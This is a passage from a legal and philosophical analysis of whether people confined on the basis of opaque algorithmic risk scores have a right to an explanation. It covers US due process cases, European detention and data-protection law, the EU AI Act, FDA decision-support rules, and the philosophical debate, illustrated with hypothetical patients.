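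Courts usually apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide whether due process requires an extra safeguard. They weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under existing procedures and the probable value of the safeguard; and the government's interest, including cost. George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had been terminated, argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court ruled against him, partly because it thought such decisions usually depended on routine and reliable medical reports.

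Ruth's interest is much greater than Eldridge's. Her case for an explanation would depend mostly on the second consideration, because she would have to show that an explanation could catch errors that cheaper safeguards would miss. A list of the records behind her score would expose the misplaced emergency visits at very little cost to the hospital. Tracing her score through 600 trees would cost much more and might reveal nothing useful. The *Mathews* balance therefore supports disclosing the inputs and validation results more clearly than it supports explaining the whole model. The hospital's best counterargument is urgency, but that argument weakens after the first few days, once there is time for a hearing.

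### Detention under the European Convention

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits the lawful detention of "persons of unsound mind". The leading case is *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979). Dutch authorities put Frits Winterwerp in a psychiatric hospital in 1968, first on a mayor's emergency order and then on repeated court orders. The courts never heard him or told him about the proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights held that, except in emergencies, objective medical expertise must reliably show a true mental disorder. The disorder must also be serious enough to warrant confinement, and the confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. The Court found that Winterwerp's detention met these conditions but that the Netherlands had violated his right to court review.

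A model's score could not replace the medical evidence that *Winterwerp* requires, because a probability of suicide or violence is not a diagnosis. A psychiatrist could still use the score when judging whether a disorder is serious enough to justify confinement.

Article 5(2) gives everyone who is arrested a right to hear the reasons promptly, in a language they understand. In *Van der Leer v. the Netherlands* (1990), the Court applied this to a psychiatric patient who learned of her detention order only when staff put her in isolation. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990), it explained that officials must state the essential legal and factual grounds in simple, non-technical language, so that the person can challenge the detention in court. The statement "A program scored you at 0.31" is simple, but it contains no fact about Ruth's behavior or condition that she could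 dispute.

Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives a detained person the right to have a court decide speedily whether the detention is lawful. The court must be able to review the substance of the decision to detain. In *X v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights found the English review inadequate because judges could check whether officials had followed the law in recalling a patient to a secure hospital, but could not properly examine whether his condition justified the recall.

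*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) is probably the closest European precedent on hidden evidence. The government had detained foreign terrorism suspects partly on secret material. The Court held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to answer them, and that general assertions are not enough if the decision rests mainly on undisclosed material. A vendor that refused to disclose its model would seem to create the same problem. The ruling is harder to apply to a model that is disclosed but too complex to understand. The hospital could give Ruth's lawyer all 600 trees, and Ruth would still be unable to answer the score. The Court has not said whether full disclosure would be enough then.

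### The view that no evidence is enough

Some opponents of commitment would object to any predictive model, however accurate or explainable. Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities provides that a disability shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty. In its 2015 guidelines, the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this as an absolute ban on detention based on an actual or perceived impairment, even when officials also cite a danger to the person or to others. In the committee's view, mental health laws that allow such detention are discriminatory because they confine people with a diagnosis for risks that would not justify confining anyone else.

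If the disability committee is right, neither a perfect explanation nor a perfect prediction could make the commitment lawful. Most governments and courts have not accepted its view. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, allows psychiatric detention as a last resort to prevent serious harm. In *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights noted the disability committee's position and said that Article 5, as currently interpreted, contains no such ban. The United States has signed but not ratified the disability convention.

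### Doubtful predictions in plain view

Courts that do permit confinement have often dealt with predictions of doubtful accuracy. An extreme American example is *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer and could sentence him to death only if it found that he would probably commit more violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would, and one put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong two times out of three, a PPV of about 33%, slightly below the Danish model's.

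The Court allowed the testimony. It noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and it trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad predictions. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Defenders of predictive models can fairly say that American law has accepted worse evidence for a graver decision. But *Barefoot* relied on the defense being able to question the expert about how he reached his conclusion, which a lawyer cannot do with a program.

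Risk scores are common in hearings to commit sex offenders after their prison sentences end. Experts often use the Static-99, which scores ten items such as age and previous offenses, and anyone can recompute the result. Defense lawyers have argued that a group's reoffending rate is too weak a basis for predicting what one man will do. In *In re Commitment of Simons* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court held that professionals generally accepted such instruments, so trial judges did not need a special hearing on the underlying science. New Jersey's highest court had already admitted them in *In re Commitment of R.S.* (2002) as part of the basis for an expert's opinion. In both states the defense could see how the score worked and challenge it before the judge or jury.

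A transparent tool may still be inaccurate for some of the people it scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, objected to the prison service's use of five psychological and actuarial tools, including the Static-99, because their developers had studied mainly non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. Officials had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it. The Court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

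### Scores that outsiders could not check

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had a pre-sentence report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made it treated the weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program had combined his answers.

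In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into COMPAS, and that the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that include COMPAS to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that no one had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

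The restriction would be a serious obstacle if courts applied it to psychiatry, since commitment is a decision about whether to confine. But the court imposed it partly because COMPAS was designed for managing offenders, not for sentencing them. A vendor could design a model specifically for commitment and argue that the restriction did not apply.

Two federal trial courts were more demanding, although no one in those cases faced confinement. Houston's school district used students' test results to score its teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. A private company calculated the scores with secret software, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. If one teacher's score was wrong, the district would not correct it, because that meant rerunning the analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School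 District* (2017), the judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He wrote that the company could keep its software secret, but that the district might then have to give up its policy. The case settled before trial.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) concerned a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets fell sharply, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the state had to disclose it, the plaintiffs found that officials had discarded most of their data because it contained errors and built the formula on the rest. The court held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and that the state's notices did not tell people why their budgets had changed.

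| Case | Did the court require an explanation of the method? | Proof of accuracy? | A chance to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barefoot* | No | No | Yes, through cross-examination and opposing experts |
| *Simons* | The method was already public | General acceptance among professionals | Yes, at the hearing |
| *Ewert* | The tools were not secret | Yes, research on Indigenous prisoners | Not the issue |
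| *Loomis* | No, only a warning of secrecy | No, only a warning about validation | Yes, but only to the inputs |
| *Houston* | Enough to let a teacher check a score | Not decided | Yes |
| *K.W.* | Yes, of why a budget changed | Yes | Yes |

The role of the prediction explains these courts' scrutiny better than the stakes do. Houston's teachers got closer scrutiny of their scores than Barefoot got of the prediction that contributed to his death sentence. In Houston and Idaho, the number nearly settled the matter by itself, and nobody involved could explain or defend it. Barefoot's lawyers could question the people who testified before the jury, and Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence. By this logic, a commitment that depended on a score would need much more support than one in which the score merely confirmed what a physician had seen.

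### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts have considered a rule that addresses this problem more directly. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when a party submits a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to that output. In May 2025 the advisory committee on evidence voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal for comment, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Department of Justice cast the dissenting vote and later predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

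The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but chose to study it further instead of advancing it. The new text, which appears in the committee chair's report (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*), would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by establishing a low error rate, for example with validation studies.

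Under the draft, the lack of an explanation would be a serious weakness, but evidence of accuracy could make up for it. Other considerations in the note are whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The Danish model would do poorly on these criteria in an American courtroom because nobody has tested it outside one Danish region.

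"A low rate of error" also needs a definition. In the invented example of 1,000 evaluations, the model was wrong about only 10.5% of the people, but most of its flags were mistaken. If the event were very rare, a program that flagged nobody would have an even lower error rate. A judge deciding whether to confine a flagged person would need the PPV, the share of flags that are correct.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panelists at hearings on October 15 had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By November 3, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing"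 the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the rule survived, it would not govern most commitments, because state courts handle them under their own rules of evidence.

### How far the duty to give reasons extends

Under the constitutional and European cases, whoever confines a person must have a lawful ground and, outside an emergency, must state reasons that the person can contest. A score alone does not meet that requirement, however accurate the model. It is unsettled whether whoever confines the person must also explain how each piece of evidence supporting those reasons was produced. Courts have never asked human experts for such an explanation, though their intuitions can be as hard to trace as a neural network's output, but lawyers can question the experts.

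No court in these cases ruled on a model that its makers could not understand. COMPAS and the Houston scores were secret, and the Idaho formula rested on bad data. The owners could have fixed those problems by disclosing more or testing better. A hospital that disclosed everything, validated its model locally and had a physician give independent reasons would have a respectable argument that it had satisfied due process. The argument would be much weaker if the physician would have released the patient without the score, because the deciding evidence would then be a score that nobody at the hearing could explain.

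## What do data-protection, AI and medical-device laws require of an opaque model?

The cases on due process and detention concern whoever confines the patient. Other laws apply to whoever holds her data or sells the program, and most apply whether or not she gets a hearing. Two European Union laws deal with explanation directly. The closest equivalent in American medical law is a rule about which software does not need federal review.

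Ruth lives in Pittsburgh, where EU law does not protect her. To compare US and EU law, suppose a second Ruth lives in Vienna with the same history and score of 0.31.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Confinement obviously does. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it. (This is the EU's own highest court, separate from the European Court of Human Rights.)

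The ban does not apply if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Only the exception for decisions authorized by law could cover commitment, since a person confined against her will has not consented. Because any psychiatric score would use health data, the decision would also need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognized in law. Legislators would therefore have to pass a law allowing it before a program could commit anyone in Vienna on its own.

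The word "solely" looks like a large loophole, because a physician signs the form and the hospital can argue that a human decided and the program only advised. *SCHUFA* raised a similar problem. A German credit agency calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and passes it to banks, which decide whether to lend. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that in these circumstances the score itself was the decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

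Ruth would have the same problem if a vendor calculated her score and the hospital knew nothing about the trees. The ruling therefore probably covers a hospital whose physicians nearly always follow the vendor's score. That would be hard to prove, though, because physicians who commit 95% of high-scoring patients may be deferring to the program or may be seeing the same danger themselves. To tell the difference, the hospital would need to record each physician's opinion before showing the score, then see how often it changed. The ruling applies less clearly to a hospital that runs its own model, because the patient would then know whom to ask. A court would still have to decide whether the physician's part was more than a formality.

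Sentencing and parole mostly fall outside the GDPR. A separate EU directive covers the use of personal data to prosecute crimes and carry out sentences. Like the GDPR, it restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not explicitly cover the logic behind them.

### What a usable explanation contains

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that rated her credit as very good, which did little to explain the refusal. It claimed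 that any further information was a trade secret.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A hospital would fail this test if it handed Ruth all 600 trees. It would also fail if it gave her nothing on the grounds that the trees were too complicated, because the Court ruled that complexity does not remove the duty to explain.

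However, the Court did not require a model that people can read. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A hospital could produce one for Ruth, without anyone understanding the trees, by deleting the two emergency visits from her record and running the program again. If her score fell from 0.31 to 0.12, she would learn that the visits mattered a great deal, and since they belong to another woman, she would know what to challenge. The Court did not consider the technical question of how reliable such after-the-fact explanations are.

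The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or a data-protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she can see. It also held that EU law does not allow Austria's provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever this would compromise a trade secret. The Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, by contrast, left the weights in COMPAS secret.

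Ruth may not need Article 22 to discover the mistake about the emergency visits. The GDPR separately lets people see the personal data an organization holds about them and have errors corrected, even if a human made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has pointed out that the general right to see the data lets people check whether they are correct. This right also covers profiles the organization has generated, so Ruth could ask for the score too. But organizations normally have up to a month to answer, and an emergency hold like Pennsylvania's lasts five days, so the answer could easily arrive after Ruth had gone home.

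### Is a commitment model "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The main duties in the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits. It also qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body under a product-safety law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. The duties start on different dates for the two groups, and patients have a right to an explanation only for systems in Annex III.

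Annex III does not mention psychiatric commitment, but it does include systems that classify emergency calls or help dispatch the police, systems for triaging emergency patients, and systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to them. A score that a hotline official uses to decide whether to send the police would probably qualify, as would one that a judge uses when deciding whether to extend a hold. The emergency physician's score is harder to classify. A lawyer could call it triage, but that term usually refers to deciding who gets treated first rather than whether someone can leave.

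The physician's score would more likely qualify as a medical device. EU device law covers software with a medical purpose, including the prediction of disease, and generally requires outside assessment if the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A suicide-risk score intended to guide treatment fits that description fairly well. A score that predicted only violence might not, since violence is not a disease. If that score was not a device and a court also rejected the triage argument, it could fall outside the high-risk rules. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification. The final version may resolve some of these questions.

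| Who uses the score | Likely route to high-risk status | Patient's right to an explanation under Article 86 | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline official deciding whether to send police | Annex III, emergency calls | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Emergency physician deciding on a hold | Annex I, medical device | No, unless the score also counts as triage | August 2, 2028 |
| Judge deciding on an extension | Annex III, administration of justice | Yes | December 2, 2027 |

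A model that predicts violence may also fall under the Act's ban, in force since February 2025, on systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Ruth's program predicts charges for violent crime, among other events, entirely from records. The ban probably doesn't cover the hospital's use, because it is meant for policing and a physician also examines the patient. A vendor could still avoid the question by leaving criminal charges out of the events the model is trained to predict.

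### What the Act requires, and when

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the organization using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand those limitations, watch for their tendency to over-rely on the system, and override it.

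These articles directly benefit the hospital, not the patient, and they do not clearly rule out an opaque model, because the Act's wording supports two readings. If a vendor shows that its probabilities are well calibrated for patients like Ruth, and trains physicians in what 0.31 does and does not mean, it could plausibly say that the physicians can interpret the output, even though nobody can trace it through the trees. A stricter regulator could answer that a physician who does not know what drove the score cannot tell when to override it.

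Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand an explanation when an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But it requires less information about the model. It mostly requires something close to a justification of the decision, rather than an explanation of the score. For example, "The official saw a score of 0.31, but sent the police because your brother said you had eaten almost nothing for nine days" might well be enough, even without an account of how the model produced 0.31.

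The main weakness of the right to an explanation is that it covers only systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The Ruth in Vienna could demand an explanation of the decision to send the police, but probably not of the physician's decision to hold her, which takes away her liberty for days.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Annex III systems now have until December 2, 2027, and medical devices until August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 86 is probably of little use for now, because the Omnibus postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk.

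A vendor that lawfully supplies even one copy of a model before the relevant date can keep supplying identical copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could keep an old model indefinitely, but the Danish model's performance tended to decline with age, and retraining to restore it might count as a significant change.

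The European Union also gave the European Commission the power to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, for products whose own safety laws provide equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to set any such limits. Medical devices are eligible, so it is not yet certain how much of either article will apply to the physician's score.

### The American test of independent review

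In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with ordinary medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
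- It supports a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion resembles a duty to explain. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of it. The guidance is not binding, and the agency has already replaced the January 6 version with one dated January 29. Under the guidance, the clinician should get a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, how the developers built it, what data they used and how it performed in validation. She should also see the relevant facts about the patient and be told which are missing or look wrong. This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary.

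Much of this is evidence of accuracy rather than an explanation of the score. A vendor can describe its general approach as machine learning and still qualify if the rest of the information is good enough for a clinician to judge the recommendation. But she must also be able to understand the inputs. The Danish model would have difficulty meeting this requirement because many of its predictors are unnamed numbers from a language model.

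A program for emergency commitment would also fail because the decision is urgent. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. An examination under Pennsylvania's two-hour deadline would presumably count as urgent. On this reasoning, even a readable model, such as an app that adds up a simple points table, could lose the exemption, though a physician could check its arithmetic in seconds.

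In the FDA's examples, regulation also depends on how far ahead a program predicts. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event within 24 hours. PRIME, the Ontario hospital's model, also predicts only 24 hours ahead, so a US version would probably need review. A program that helped an outpatient clinic decide whom to offer a crisis plan would have a better claim to the exemption. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so a program for hotline officials would have a weaker claim.

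Decision-support software that fails the test can still be legal, but the FDA regulates it like other medical devices, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Depending on the risk and on what is already on the market, the manufacturer may have to show that its program is substantially equivalent to an existing device, or that it is safe and effective in its own right. An opaque model with strong evidence could pass. A developer can therefore either make the basis of the software's advice reviewable or submit the software to FDA review, but for urgent decisions only FDA review is available.

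Whether a person may be confined depends on state commitment law and the Constitution, so FDA clearance would not settle it. The FDA also has no role when a program has no medical purpose. COMPAS, whose risk scores are used in sentencing, is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it.

### US states, the UK and Canada

State laws on AI in health care have mostly dealt with other problems. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or other qualified professional, not an algorithm, make an insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That law protects patients who want treatment and cannot get it, which is roughly the opposite of Ruth's situation. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, although in an emergency they may wait until it is reasonably possible to do so. A patient in Texas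 would learn that AI was used but not why it gave her a particular score. Pennsylvania's commitment law does not mention software.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organizations can now automate many important decisions if they tell the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information remain more restricted, so a fully automated commitment would still need explicit consent or specific legal authority. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and organizations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A physician who signs whatever the program indicates would presumably not be meaningfully involved. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but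 they are not bound by either case because both were decided after Brexit.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide alone, so the argument over "solely" does not arise. Agencies rate each system's impact at one of four levels. At the top two levels a human must make the final decision, and a person who is refused a benefit or service must receive a meaningful explanation. But the Directive applies only to the federal government, and commitment is a provincial matter, so it would not cover PRIME in Ontario or a Quebec court's treatment orders. It is more relevant to the federal prison service, whose risk tools Jeffrey Ewert challenged.

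### One score in Vienna and Pittsburgh

Suppose that in both cities a vendor supplies the program, and the emergency physician sees the 0.31, then examines Ruth and holds her because she has gone nine days without food.

In Vienna, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply, because the physician had her own reasons and the score did not determine her decision. Ruth can still ask for her records and her score and have the misplaced visits removed. Once the AI Act's device rules take effect, the vendor will have to give the hospital enough information to interpret the score, unless the Commission limits that duty. Ruth will probably not get an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act.

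In Pittsburgh, the program is a medical device because the decision is urgent. The FDA may ask the vendor for evidence that it works, but Ruth has no right under device law to learn how it scored her. She may never find out that the program exists unless the hospital asks a court to hold her for longer than five days.

Now suppose the physician would have sent Ruth home if not for the score, and physicians at this hospital almost never go against it. In Vienna she has a good argument under *SCHUFA* that the program made the decision. If she is right, she is entitled to an explanation of the score, and the hold was unlawful unless a statute authorized automated commitment. In Pittsburgh these facts don't change how the device rules apply. Her lawyer would have to argue that the physician never really made the finding that Pennsylvania's Act requires.

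| Rule | Who must get an explanation | Can proof of accuracy replace it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The patient, if the score effectively decides | No | Scores that only inform a physician |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The hospital and its staff | Unclear; the Act requires accuracy as well | The patient |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The patient, for Annex III systems | No | Systems that are high-risk only as medical devices |
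| FDA exemption | The clinician | Partly, since validation results are part of the basis she reviews | Urgent decisions |
| FDA device review | Nobody outside the agency, as a rule | Yes | Whether the confinement is justified |

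## Does a confined person have a moral claim to an explanation?

In Pittsburgh, Ruth has almost no legal right to learn why a program scored her at 0.31. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs her, partly because they disagree about what people want when they ask for an explanation. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, points out that someone who asks "why?" after an adverse decision wants reasons that justify the decision, not only its causes. Ruth might therefore have a claim to the reasons for her confinement, an account of how the program scored her, both, or neither.

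Ruth's physician had good reasons for holding her that did not depend on the program, so a second imaginary patient, whose physician had no such reasons, is a better test of the arguments.

### A mistake in Owen's record

Owen is 41 and has barely slept for five nights. On Tuesday he threatened to kill a neighbor, fetched a hammer, then put it down and went home. His sister called the hotline, and police took him to the hospital. The threat and the hammer may well satisfy the part of Pennsylvania's Act that concerns past conduct, so the physician has to decide whether violence is reasonably likely to recur. Owen is calmer now and his sister has offered to stay with him, so the physician is inclined to send him home.

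Then she looks at the program, which gives Owen a score of 0.44. The hospital flags anything above 0.40, and she decides to hold him. She does not know that the score depends heavily on a police contact from 2017. Owen had called the police about a fight outside a bar, and a clerk entered him as the suspect. Without that mistake, his score would be 0.19.

### Speaking up for oneself

The most influential argument for a right to explanation comes from Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. It rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, to plan around them, and to object when officials get something wrong. In outline:

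1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. If people cannot avoid an institution that has serious power over their lives, it is fair and legitimate only if they can advocate for themselves within it.
3. They cannot do so without explanations of the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people subject to such institutions have a right to explanations.

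Commitment meets the description in premise 2 because the patient has no choice about taking part. But the interest in planning applies less well to commitment than to criminal law. People can usually avoid punishment by obeying the law, but Ruth, who believes that someone is poisoning her food, cannot simply decide to eat to avoid commitment.

Planning matters more between episodes, when a patient is well and wants to stay out of the hospital. Even then, knowing the model's weights might harm her. If she learned that emergency visits raise her score, she might stay home the next time she needed help. Vredenburgh's argument avoids this problem because the explanations she thinks people need for planning cover what generally causes good and bad outcomes, not how a model calculates. A psychiatrist can tell a patient what tends to prevent a crisis without mentioning the model.

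The interest in objecting to mistakes is much stronger here. Vredenburgh defends premise 3 against the objection that a patient needs only some evidence of a mistake in order to object. She uses the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected from all of the several low-skill service jobs he applied for. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles it. Most people with the same information would not have known that they had grounds to complain, because they would not have known why the employers thought the test was relevant. Similarly, "police contact, 2017" would mean little to Owen unless someone told him that it counted as a sign of future violence.

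Premise 4 limits what the right can require. Vredenburgh lets institutions use a complex model and explain its decisions through simpler, high-level rules that are only approximately true of it, provided that people also get free help from experts and advocates. But she accepts that some procedures cannot be explained even this way. Her right to explanation rules out such a procedure if it imposes serious harm and people have no opportunity to learn how to comply with its rules. That would probably exclude a program that committed people by itself. It is less clear that it excludes a program that a physician consults, since the physician can explain the legal rule she applied and why she thought the patient met it.

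Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right, because an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or worse than some alternative at securing the same benefits. They also argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

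The objection that cases like Owen's are rare is weaker in commitment than elsewhere. The obvious alternative to an explanation is an audit, which looks for patterns across many patients and reports months later. An audit might protect future patients, but Owen's emergency hold would probably be over by then. The objection that something else would work better is harder to answer, because Owen could discover the clerk's mistake without learning anything about how the program works.

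Another objection is that a patient in crisis may be unable to use an explanation. After five nights without sleep, Owen might not follow one, and Ruth might conclude that the program was part of the plot to poison her. The usual reply is that a lawyer, a relative or a judge can use it for them. Vredenburgh's free advocates would help here too. She thinks nearly everyone needs such help with complicated institutions, so psychiatric patients are not a special case.

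This reply works well at a hearing but less well in the first 120 hours, because a Pennsylvania court appoints a lawyer only when the hospital asks to extend the hold. Relatives are not always on the patient's side either, and Owen's sister made the call that brought him in. But most patients will eventually be able to understand an explanation. If the hospital records one at the time, Owen can use it after he recovers to have the 2017 entry corrected before his next crisis. His present condition is a reason to give the explanation to someone else now and to him later, but it does not excuse the hospital from having one.

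### A good track record and a bad decision

Evidence that a model usually works does not help Owen show that it was wrong about him. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate that question from whether an institution is justified in using the model, which depends partly on its track record across everyone it scores. Experts have to assess that record, and the developers and the institution bear the burden of proof. A member of the public can reasonably rely on an assurance that competent people have done this work.

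Contesting a decision is different because it concerns one person and one past event. The person affected has to find the error, and the institution may not want him to find it. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed, corrected or run again.

Suppose a program is right about 95% of patients. Owen can accept all the evidence for that figure and still claim to be among the other 5%. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan. A hospital's model flags him as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the model has learned a sensible pattern. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If he learns that his diet caused the flag, he can explain why the pattern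 does not apply to him, without disputing the model's accuracy for other people.

How much Owen has to prove depends on what he asks for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision, and they adopt the lower standard for contestability. If Owen's sister found the 2017 police report, which names him as the caller, that would easily justify a review. To overturn the hold, someone would have to correct the entry, run the program again, and ask the physician whether she would still hold him with a score of 0.19.

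First, though, Owen or his sister has to discover the error. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how the result would have changed if some fact had been different, might reveal it: "If you had not been a suspect in 2017, your score would have been 0.19." But many such statements can be true of the same score. The hospital might instead tell Owen that he would have scored 0.36 if he had refilled a prescription, which would not reveal the clerk's mistake. An institution that wanted to avoid complaints could always choose the less revealing statement.

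In Huang and Grote's own example of a clerical error, a bank has the wrong figures for the debts of a mortgage applicant, Aisha. They conclude that the bank should just check its records with her. The hospital could do the same by reading Owen the main entries the program used, ideally before the physician sees the score. Asking "Were you a suspect in an assault in 2017?" takes a few seconds and doesn't require understanding the program's 600 trees. This supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because the simplest remedy for the error is not an explanation.

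But checking the records would not catch every mistake of this kind. Suppose the clerk made no error, but the program uses an input called "police contact in the past ten years", which counts callers and suspects alike. If the hospital asks Owen whether he had contact with the police in 2017, he will say yes. The record is accurate, yet the program treats a man who called for help as if he had started a fight. To object, Owen needs to know what the input covers and roughly how much it affects the prediction.

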